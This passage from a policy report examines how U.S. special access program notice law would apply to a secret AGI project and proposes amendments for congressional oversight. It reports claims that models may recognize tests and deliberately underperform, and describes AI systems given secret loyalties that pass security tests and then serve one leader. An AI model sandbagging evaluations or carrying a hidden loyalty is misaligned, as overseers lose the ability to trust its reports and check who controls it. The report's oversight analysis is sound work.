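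If the program is an ordinary SAP, the more than 150 members of Congress on the committees that section 119 names could learn of it on 1 March. The notice might contain little more than a code name. But the Pentagon's rules give these members access to SAPs in their committee's jurisdiction, so they could spend March asking what the program is for, how much it will cost and who can shut it down. Each committee would have at most two cleared aides to help. Most other members would not know about the program on either date.

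If the Secretary of Defense waives the program, the Pentagon would probably tell only the eight to twelve chairs and ranking members, along with their staff directors and security managers. On the stricter reading of section 119(f), the Pentagon must still tell every committee member on 1 March that the program exists, though not how it works. Under either reading, the Pentagon has to wait until 31 March to start the program.

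Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reported that Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats in the 2026 elections. The committee chairs in March 2027 should therefore be Democrats, so a Republican administration could not limit notice of a waived program to its allies. Some committee leaders would also be new to their posts. Mike Rogers, for example, is not seeking the waiver he needs to remain the top Republican on the House Armed Services Committee. A new ranking member might have held the post for only two months before receiving a notice about AGI.

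### The same program in another agency

The administration could place the same researchers and computers elsewhere in government, which would change both the starting date and who receives the notice.

| Host and label | Who must receive notice on 1 March 2027 | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, ordinary SAP | Defense committees | 31 March |
| Pentagon, waived SAP | Chairs and ranking members of the defense committees; arguably the full committees, for the program's existence only | 31 March |
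| NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, SAP | Defense committees, or only their chairs and ranking members if the Administrator waives the wait | 31 March, or 1 March with a waiver |
| Rest of the Energy Department outside its intelligence office, SAP | Party leaders, the department's own committees and two general oversight committees | 31 March |
| Intelligence agency, controlled access program | Intelligence and Appropriations Committees and the four party leaders | 1 March, once they have notice |
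| White House, sensitive program | The four party leaders | 31 March, with no spending until they receive a briefing |
| Any agency, ordinary classification only | Nobody under the SAP laws | Any date |
| Private laboratory, using its own money | Nobody under the SAP laws | Any date |

The Energy Department would be a natural host, because 16 national laboratories already take part in the Genesis Mission. If one of them ran the program for the NNSA and the Administrator waived the 30-day wait, work could start the same day. If it ran the program for the department's science side, no official could waive the wait, and the committees responsible for energy would have to be told.

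An intelligence agency could also start on 1 March, as soon as its notice arrived. The law on controlled access programs would not entitle the Armed Services Committees to that notice, even if the military expected to use the result. The four party leaders, including the Speaker of the House, would receive it, but they would have no right to notice of an identical program run by the Pentagon.

The White House case depends on who runs the work. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires notice of a sensitive program set up "at the direction of the President", but excludes programs that an intelligence agency carries out. If the President's staff ran the project, the four leaders would receive notice on 1 March. If the President told Clayton to run it through his own office, the intelligence law would probably apply and there would be no 30-day wait.

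### When no SAP notice is due

The Pentagon could also keep the project Top Secret and limit it to people with a need to know, without adding special access controls. Section 119 would then not apply, and neither would its companion law on ACCM unless the Pentagon used ACCM. The defense committees could still find the project in the budget, and its size would make it easier to find. The $46 billion request for AI infrastructure was larger than the highest press estimate of the entire black budget request for fiscal year 1990, before adjusting for inflation.

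But a data center's purpose is harder to identify than a bomber's. The same building can be used to run logistics software, analyze satellite images or train the most capable AI model in the world. A committee could approve the building's full cost and never learn that its main use had changed. Officials might not need to hide anything if the budget documents accurately described the purchase as computing capacity.

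The notice laws cover only government programs, so they do not apply to work a private laboratory does on its own. Mint's opinion article *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, which the government started and oversaw. If a company finishes training an AGI system on 1 March 2027 with its investors' money, no official has started a program and nobody owes Congress notice.

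Suppose the Pentagon then licenses the system in June and makes its own version a SAP. The 30-day wait would delay the military's use until July, when the system would already be four months old. If the Pentagon's version were placed under an existing umbrella, the Pentagon's current rules would not require the wait. Congress could still learn of the system from the company or the press, as it could with any commercial product, though a company that expected a classified contract might have kept the system secret.

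The government might also buy part of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that in June 2026 Trump suggested giving the public a share in AI firms, saying "You make them a partnership in this revolution". Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that the same month a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's purchases of company shares, with an oversight board and required briefings. Those briefings could alert Congress to a stake in an AI laboratory, but they might not cover what the laboratory was building and would not apply if the government only bought its product.

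Congress can also question companies directly, but this has become harder. Defense Daily reports that in 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to coordinate with the White House on those requests. The directive does not ban contractors from answering, but it gives the administration early warning of what a committee is looking for and a chance to discourage a company that depends on its contracts.

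### The report due on 1 February 2028

The Pentagon's program started on 31 March 2027. If the annual reporting requirement for new special access programs is still in force, the committees should receive the next report by 1 February 2028, 307 days after the start. That would be the first time Title 10 of the U.S. Code required a justification and a cost estimate for the program. The report on milestones and spending would follow by 1 March. If the program were waived, only the committees' chairs and ranking members might receive these details.

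The gap is long partly because of the program's start date. A program that started in early January 2028 would appear in a report within weeks. Officials who wanted to delay scrutiny could start a program in February or March, although most programs probably start when their money and staff are ready.

If the annual duty lapsed in 2021, as the Code's notes indicate, no report on the program is due on 1 February 2028. The AGI steering committee would not fill the gap, because its one report comes two months before the program starts and the law creating it expires on 31 December 2027. The defense committees would have to follow the program through the budget request, hearings and their own questions.

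A White House program would have a firmer deadline. The 2022 law on sensitive programs requires a report to the four party leaders by 1 February every year, and the Code has no note ending that duty. But the report must include milestones only for "a procurement program". A project to train a model might not qualify, and the leaders would then learn how much it had spent but not how far it had progressed. For an intelligence agency's program, the law requires briefings at least twice a year, so the committees should hear about it before February.

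### How far AI could advance between reports

Ten months is a short time in the development of a bomber, but it may be a long time in the development of AI. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a modeling problem, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the faster rate may be somewhat too high. In May the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of about four months from METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80% of the time.

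A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* days. The table applies this formula to the periods in the notice rules.

| Period | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-day wait | 11% longer tasks | 19% longer | 26% longer |
| 210 days in the Transitional Repository | 2.1 times | 3.3 times | 5.1 times |
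| 31 March 2027 to 1 February 2028 | 3.0 times | 5.7 times | 10.9 times |
| A full year between reports | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times |

If a system can do a 40-hour task when the program starts, by the February report it could do a task of about three working weeks at the slowest rate of improvement, nearly six weeks at the middle rate and eleven weeks at the fastest. Even at the slowest rate, a description from March would be badly out of date. The 30-day wait matters much less, because AI would improve by no more than about a quarter in that time.

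These figures are illustrations, not forecasts of what a secret program would achieve. In May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and the best model it had tested was already at or above that level. So nobody can use this measure to confirm that the trend continued through 2026, let alone that it will hold until 2028. Task length is also weak evidence of whether a system follows instructions or could cause a disaster. A new program might spend its first ten months constructing buildings and waiting for chips, or it might start with a company's best model and move faster than the public trend.

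### Whether the program becomes a new one

The original notice could quickly become outdated, but section 119 sets no threshold at which more spending or computing power requires a new one. Suppose that in September 2027 the researchers begin a training run with ten times the computing power of the last. The run uses the same methods in the same building, and the facts the SAP protects may not have changed, so the Pentagon would almost certainly treat it as the same program. The cost would eventually appear in the budget.

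A new model is a harder case. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction separates "structural" SAPs, which only organize the system, from "content" SAPs, which protect secrets and cannot contain sub-compartments. If the new model involved new secrets, officials could put them in a new compartment alongside the old one. Read literally, section 119(f) would require another notice and 30-day wait for that compartment, but the Pentagon applies the wait only to new umbrellas. Officials could also avoid the question by describing each model as an improved version of the last.

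Congress might hear about the new model only after the Pentagon had begun using it, because the department has no deadline for reporting changes to the information its SAPs protect. An intelligence agency, by contrast, must notify Congress before creating any new compartment, though it could avoid this by keeping successive models in the same one.

The Pentagon's 2024 instruction sets out steps for moving a secret weapon from research to military use. Once officials expect the weapon to have an operational effect within 36 months, they share information about it with the combatant commands. The responsible office must propose it for operational planning at least 18 months before its planned introduction, or as soon as tests show it works, whichever comes first. The proposal needs a written legal review. None of these steps requires notice to Congress or starts another 30-day wait.

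The 18-month lead time suits an aircraft that takes years to build. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow almost 23-fold in those 18 months, so a plan written at the start would describe a very different system from the one that existed at the end. Some important uses might also fall outside these procedures. If researchers used the model to design its successor, no combatant command would need to receive anything, and the Pentagon could still label the whole effort research.

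Apart from the annual reports, section 119 requires a later report on a program only when the Pentagon plans to change its classification or make classified information about it public. If the Pentagon planned to announce in October 2027 that it had built AGI, it would normally have to tell the defense committees 14 days beforehand. It would not have to give similar notice if it built the system and kept it secret under the same classification.

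## Arguments over whether the template fits an AGI effort

Section 119 could delay a secret AGI program by 30 days and then require little or no further reporting to Congress. The law could still serve as a template, because the alternatives also have faults and Congress could amend it.

No published work appears to apply section 119 to AGI. Researchers have written about secret military AI, autonomous cyber weapons, safeguards for a national AGI project and the danger that AI could help a small group seize power. This report infers the comparison with section 119 from their work, and some of them would prefer to start from a different law.

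### The case for the template

The defense committees have worked under section 119 since 1987. They have members and aides with access to secret programs, and long experience funding work they cannot discuss in public. If Congress had to build such a system from scratch, an AGI project might be well advanced before the system was ready.

Other democracies would need to change their laws more to require advance notice of secret work. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined whether oversight bodies in six countries could lawfully receive a report on a particular autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its authorization. It concluded that at most one, the U.S. intelligence committees, could. Britain's committee may examine an operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is not still under way. Australian law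 excludes particular operations, including proposed ones, from its committee's review. These findings rest on the paper's own reading of the statutes and concern operations, not the development of new technology. Even so, they suggest that a duty to tell legislators about secret work in advance is unusual and worth keeping.

Section 119 also requires notice to lawmakers from both parties, even when the Secretary of Defense waives standard reporting for a program. This matters more for AGI than for a bomber because a governing party could use very capable AI against its domestic rivals, who have the best reason to look for signs of such use.

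Section 119's timing is another advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that serious harm could occur while a model is still in training or in use only by its developers. Somebody could steal it, the developers could misuse it, or it could escape their control. A law that applied only when the military deployed the system would come too late for any of these. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 48 hours to report after sending forces into hostilities, and Malik and colleagues' proposed clock starts when officials authorize a deployment. Section 119 requires notice 30 days before a program begins, when it is still easy to stop.

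Finally, the system can keep secrets. The F-117A stayed unacknowledged for years even though committee leaders had access to SAP data.

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, instead suggested the covert action statute as a model for high-risk national security AI. She developed the idea in a later book, *The Double Black Box*, whose title refers to official secrecy around AI systems that are themselves hard to understand. According to Lawfare's review, her proposed law would combine reports like those for covert action and risky cyber operations with a duty to notify Congress of certain decisions. In a Just Security piece of the same name, Deeks calls the congressional committees "surrogates" because the public cannot examine secret systems for itself.

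An advantage of the covert action statute is that the President must personally approve each operation and so cannot easily disclaim it. But the statute was written for operations, and an AGI project might spend years building and testing a system before anyone used it against a foreign target. During that time, the project would look much more like a weapons program. Section 119 is therefore the better fit while the system is being built, and Deeks's model is better once it is used.

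### Abilities that appear after the notice

A notice for a new aircraft can describe roughly what the aircraft will do, because engineers choose its range and payload before they build it. AI developers have less control over what their models will be able to do. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise a model's own developers, and that nobody understands well how computing power translates into performance. An honest notice on 1 March 2027 might therefore omit the abilities that matter most a year later, because nobody knew of them yet.

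Defenders of the template can reply that oversight continues after the notice. Congress funds the Pentagon every year, so the committees can demand a new explanation before they provide more money, and section 119 added annual reports for this purpose. A sharp rise in the budget request would also be a sign to the committees that a more capable model might be coming, because a much larger training run normally requires more spending on chips and electricity.

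This reply only partly works. The annual reports appear to have lapsed in 2021. A budget request shows what the project plans to buy, not what its last model proved able to do, and better training methods can improve a model without more spending. The A-12 shows that yearly scrutiny can fail even for a program with fixed specifications.

Malik and colleagues identify a similar fault in the law on military cyber operations. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of an operation to kill or capture a particular person. But a single quarterly briefing covers all its offensive cyber operations, and that summary need not reveal any individual decision. An annual report on AGI would have the same defect over a longer period. The 48-hour rule shows that Congress is willing to require notice of a specific event when it considers the event serious enough.

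### What a report on cost leaves out

Even if Congress restored the annual reports, they would be poorly suited to an AGI effort. The U.S. Code mainly requires information on costs and milestones, which is useful for overseeing a bomber program. It does not require information on what an AI system can do, who commands it or whose instructions it will follow.

A bomber has a crew that answers to a commander, whereas an AI system's obedience depends on its training, which a few engineers carry out and outsiders cannot easily inspect. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, warns that the head of an AI project could give a system a secret loyalty. The system would pass its security tests and then serve that person once the military relied on it. A cost report on such a project could be accurate without revealing the problem.

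Section 119 sets a minimum, so the Pentagon could also describe a system's abilities under "milestones", and a committee could ask who controls it. But this depends on someone with access thinking to ask the right question, and only a few busy people have access to a waived program. Other proposals would write the questions into the law. Malik and colleagues would require officials to identify an operation's targets and foreseeable side effects and to confirm that they had reviewed the operation, without handing over the underlying evidence.

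Better questions would not guarantee reliable answers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models may be able to recognize a test and deliberately underperform, so officials could truthfully report a reassuring result that was wrong. It is easier to report who commands the system, because the committees can check an organization chart, a list of people who may give the system instructions, and a record of who approved its training. A revised report should probably put these facts ahead of test scores, since the committees can see that one official can do everything alone without understanding machine learning.

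### Few overseers for a project in few hands

A more basic problem is that the waiver restricts a program's details to a few people, and the main danger of AGI may be that a few people control it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to obey, officials to process orders and technicians to keep things running, so widespread refusal can defeat a coup. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle if leaders replaced those people with systems loyal only to themselves. A small group could also seize power through AI systems with secret loyalties, or through exclusive use of superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. The three recommend rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable systems for several independent groups.

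A waived SAP instead limits knowledge of the program to a few committee leaders. If they were deceived, intimidated or too busy, no one else in Congress would be in a position to object. Even a member with serious doubts may be able to do little alone, as Senator Rockefeller's letter shows.

The concern grows if the program is the country's only one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would probably concentrate power further, because no rival developer would have comparable systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner is more favorable to a government project, largely because he does not trust start-ups to secure the technology. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize the work, and points out that private development already gives a few companies control of powerful models.

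Defenders of the waiver answer that wider notice makes theft more likely, which is a serious drawback for AI. A spy who steals the plans for a stealth aircraft still needs a factory and years of work to build it, but one who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves, needs only computers to run it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without the government's help.

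But members of Congress do not need copies of the model's weights, and nobody proposes giving them any. Telling fifty more legislators who commands a project would not let any of them leak the model. Congress is also a small part of the risk, since congressional staff were a tiny fraction of the people on Timber Wind's access list.

A leak that revealed only the project's existence could still do harm, since a rival might respond by speeding up its own work, sabotaging the data center or threatening an attack. This is the best argument for a waiver, but it weakens as the project grows, because satellites can photograph a large data center and suppliers know who ordered the chips. The risk of theft justifies strict control over weights and training methods, but it is a much weaker reason to conceal the chain of command from most members of the defense committees.

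### The executive's control of the notice

The executive branch decides whether a project counts as a SAP, whether it is new, when it begins and whether to waive the reports. It also writes the notice. Presidents Bush and Trump also claimed that the Constitution might let them act before giving notice. An administration that wanted to hide an AGI project would have several ways to do so, most of them at least arguably lawful.

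Congress has the same difficulty with less secret matters. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI and federal agencies, notes that agencies know far more than their overseers and produce most of the records that oversight relies on. In a SAP, Congress also cannot turn to the press, outside experts or lawsuits for another account.

Malik and colleagues recognize a related flaw in their own proposal. The duty originally arose once officials had internally established who was responsible for an operation, so officials could escape it by never making that finding. Malik and colleagues fixed this by attaching the duty to the authorization itself. Section 119 has a similar weakness, because the word "initiated" lets the Pentagon decide when a program has started. A law that named an observable event, such as the first day of special access controls or the first payment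 to a contractor, would leave less room for delay.

A fair reply is that no notice law can stop a president determined to break it, so section 119 is not unusual in being open to evasion. The rule still affects the many officials who want to obey the law. Budget officers may refuse to release money, and lawyers may refuse to approve a plan. In 2004, senior officials who were ready to resign forced changes to the NSA's surveillance program when Congress could not.

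That reply is persuasive for today's government, but it depends on human cooperation that AI could make unnecessary. If AI systems did the project's accounting, contracting and legal review, fewer people would be in a position to object. Congress therefore has good reason to settle the rules early, while a secret project still needs hundreds of people.

A statute such as section 119 would at least be harder to discard than an executive order, because a president could not repeal it alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that the order lapsed when it was reversed in January 2025.

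### A firm wait and money that depends on notice

Congress amends defense law nearly every year and could use the annual defense bill to change section 119. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026 already proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon to study the technology's implications for national security.

The simplest change would be to state that the 30-day wait applies to waived programs and that nobody can waive it. If the text also named who must receive notice before the 30 days begin, it would address the doubt on that point. Sections 3348 and 3348a, which cover civilian departments and the White House, already impose a wait without a waiver. The same amendment should cover the NNSA and the intelligence agencies, because an administration in a hurry could otherwise place the project there.

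The drawback is a month's delay, which could matter if a foreign rival were very close behind. Congress could borrow section 119a's exception for emergencies, which would make the wait less strict but would also remove a president's most sympathetic reason for ignoring it. But a firm wait achieves little by itself, because members who have received only a code name can't make use of the thirty days.

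A permanent funding bar would do more, because section 119 has no penalty of its own. One model is section 3348a of the U.S. Code, which makes spending depend on a briefing. With an equivalent for the Pentagon, the bar would no longer need annual renewal. It would also cover programs already under way, so officials could not avoid it by arguing that the work began years ago.

Such a bar could cause harm if it took effect suddenly. If a dispute over the briefing stopped all payments to a running AGI project, the guards, the security engineers and the staff who monitor the model would lose their funding along with the researchers trying to make it more capable. Congress should exempt money spent on securing the system or shutting it down. It should also define the briefing, because section 3348a does not specify its contents and an official could claim that a two-minute briefing met the requirement.

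The bar would not apply to a private laboratory that spent its investors' money. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter of Trump's Super Intelligence Force proposes examining whether laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Even if such a requirement became law, Congress would not necessarily receive the notices.

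### More recipients and people who can question the experts

Notifying more members of Congress would address the concentration of power. The law on controlled access programs is a useful precedent because it requires notice to full committees and party leaders. For an AGI project, Congress could also require notice to the Armed Services Committees.

Informing all hundred and fifty committee members would increase the risk of leaks and weaken the sense of responsibility, since each member may assume that somebody else is paying attention. Congress could limit the risk of leaks by telling all of them that the project exists, what it is for, who commands it and what it costs, while restricting details of training methods and security arrangements to the leaders and a few specialists. The division would not always be clean, because a description of what a system can do may itself be sensitive,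 but it would preserve most of the secrecy that protects against theft.

Notifying more people would help little if none of them could judge what they heard. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* observes that committee staff have too much to cover and cannot match agency specialists, who have expertise and far more time for each problem. Each committee would need at least a few cleared people who understood how AI systems are trained and tested.

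Those people would need the right to question the project's experts. Malik and colleagues propose that an oversight body should be able to interview, in closed session, the technical staff who reviewed an operation, an idea they took from the practice of Britain's intelligence committee under the Justice and Security Act 2013. A misleading letter is easy to write, but several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent through repeated questioning about what they had examined. The researchers acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this claim for secret programs. They also cite an older finding from political science that legislators tend to avoid routine inspection because it takes a lot of time and effort, and prefer to wait for someone to raise an alarm. They answer that each dated notice would give the committee a specific event to investigate, which is more manageable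 than an open-ended search.

Existing auditors could do some of this work. An inspector general can obtain an agency's records and investigate serious dangers to public safety, and GAO can audit federal programs. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has the technical expertise to test how an AGI project manages its risks. She suggests a special inspector general, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

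The expense would be small compared with the project's cost, but suitable people are scarce. Many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to, which creates a conflict of interest. The Pentagon would also still control their access unless the statute gave them a right to it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes AI tools that would help committees search the records of major regulations. A similar tool could help with large volumes of classified test results, as long as the committee did not rely on the model it was overseeing. The article also concedes that no tool can help legislators who do not want to do the work.

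### An expiry date for waivers

The covert action law's 180-day rule, which requires the President to widen access or explain why not, is a model for limiting the indefinite secrecy of waived SAPs. Canadian law takes a similar approach. Malik and colleagues report that a minister there may stop a parliamentary committee from reviewing an ongoing activity, but must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the activity ends.

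For AGI, 180 days may be too long. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it almost triples in 180 days and grows by about two-thirds in 90. A shorter limit would require the Secretary to justify the waiver more often, and officials might copy the previous justification. It could also force disclosure of a genuine secret too soon. Allowing renewal would reduce that risk, but only if each renewal went to the full committee with a written reason, so that members knew information was being withheld from them.

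An expiry date attached to section 119(e) might affect almost nothing, because the main reports covered by that subsection seem to have lapsed. The expiry date should apply instead to the Pentagon's practice of closing whole programs to most committee members.

### Fresh notice when the system changes

None of these changes covers abilities that emerge after a program starts. To cover those, Congress would have to require a new notice when the project changes substantially. The U.S. Code's rule on moving a capability out of a controlled access program is a partial precedent. If Congress is told when a system moves to another compartment, it would be strange not to tell it when the system becomes ten times more capable.

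Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal reports within an AGI project at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever computing power rises by a set amount or a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. These reports would go to the project's leaders and auditors, but Congress could use the same triggers.

She measures computing power as "effective compute", which also counts improvements in training methods. By her account, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If the law required notice each time a project's effective compute grew by a factor of *r*, total growth by a factor of *g* would produce log *g* / log *r* notices, rounded down. Hundredfold growth would produce six notices at OpenAI's threshold, three at Anthropic's and two at Google DeepMind's.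 A committee could manage any of these numbers.

Each trigger has a weakness. Officials could dispute how much a better method adds to effective compute. Counting only the chips and the hours they ran would be easier to audit but would miss improvements in method. A list of abilities comes closest to what Congress wants to know, but it works only if someone runs the right tests and the model does not hide what it can do. Quarterly reports are the hardest to evade because they require no judgment about whether anything has changed, but a great deal could happen between reports. Using all three seems worth the extra paperwork.

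A new 30-day wait for every notice would be harder to justify. At Anthropic's threshold, hundredfold growth would delay the project by about 90 days in total, and researchers might split up their work to avoid reaching the next threshold. Congress could require immediate notice for most changes and reserve the wait for a few serious steps, such as letting a model design its successor or access weapons.

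### Approval instead of notice

Under all of these amendments, Congress would have a right to be notified, but the program could go ahead unless Congress acted. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, proposes reversing that default for certain uses. Congress would designate high-risk areas of government in which the executive could not deploy AI without congressional approval. To get approval, the President would have to submit a detailed proposal describing the system and its safeguards.

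This would give a committee much more bargaining power, because the project would stop, rather than proceed, if the committee did not respond. It would also give a single stubborn faction much more power, and members could not easily hold an informed vote on a program that most of them were not allowed to know about. LawAI's proposal covers deployment, so it would also need to cover training to address risks that arise inside the laboratory. A president would probably object to it even more strongly than to a 30-day wait.

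Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a compromise in which Congress creates an expert board with the power to block a large training run or certain uses of a new model. One of her precedents is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its five members need relevant expertise and Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, hers would make binding decisions. A few cleared experts could vote quickly without exposing the program to all of Congress.

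But her board would judge only technical safety and leave the strategic use of the system to others. It could stop a model that seemed likely to escape control and still approve one that obeyed a would-be autocrat perfectly. Congress would have to widen the board's mandate to include the chain of command, or have its own committees review it.
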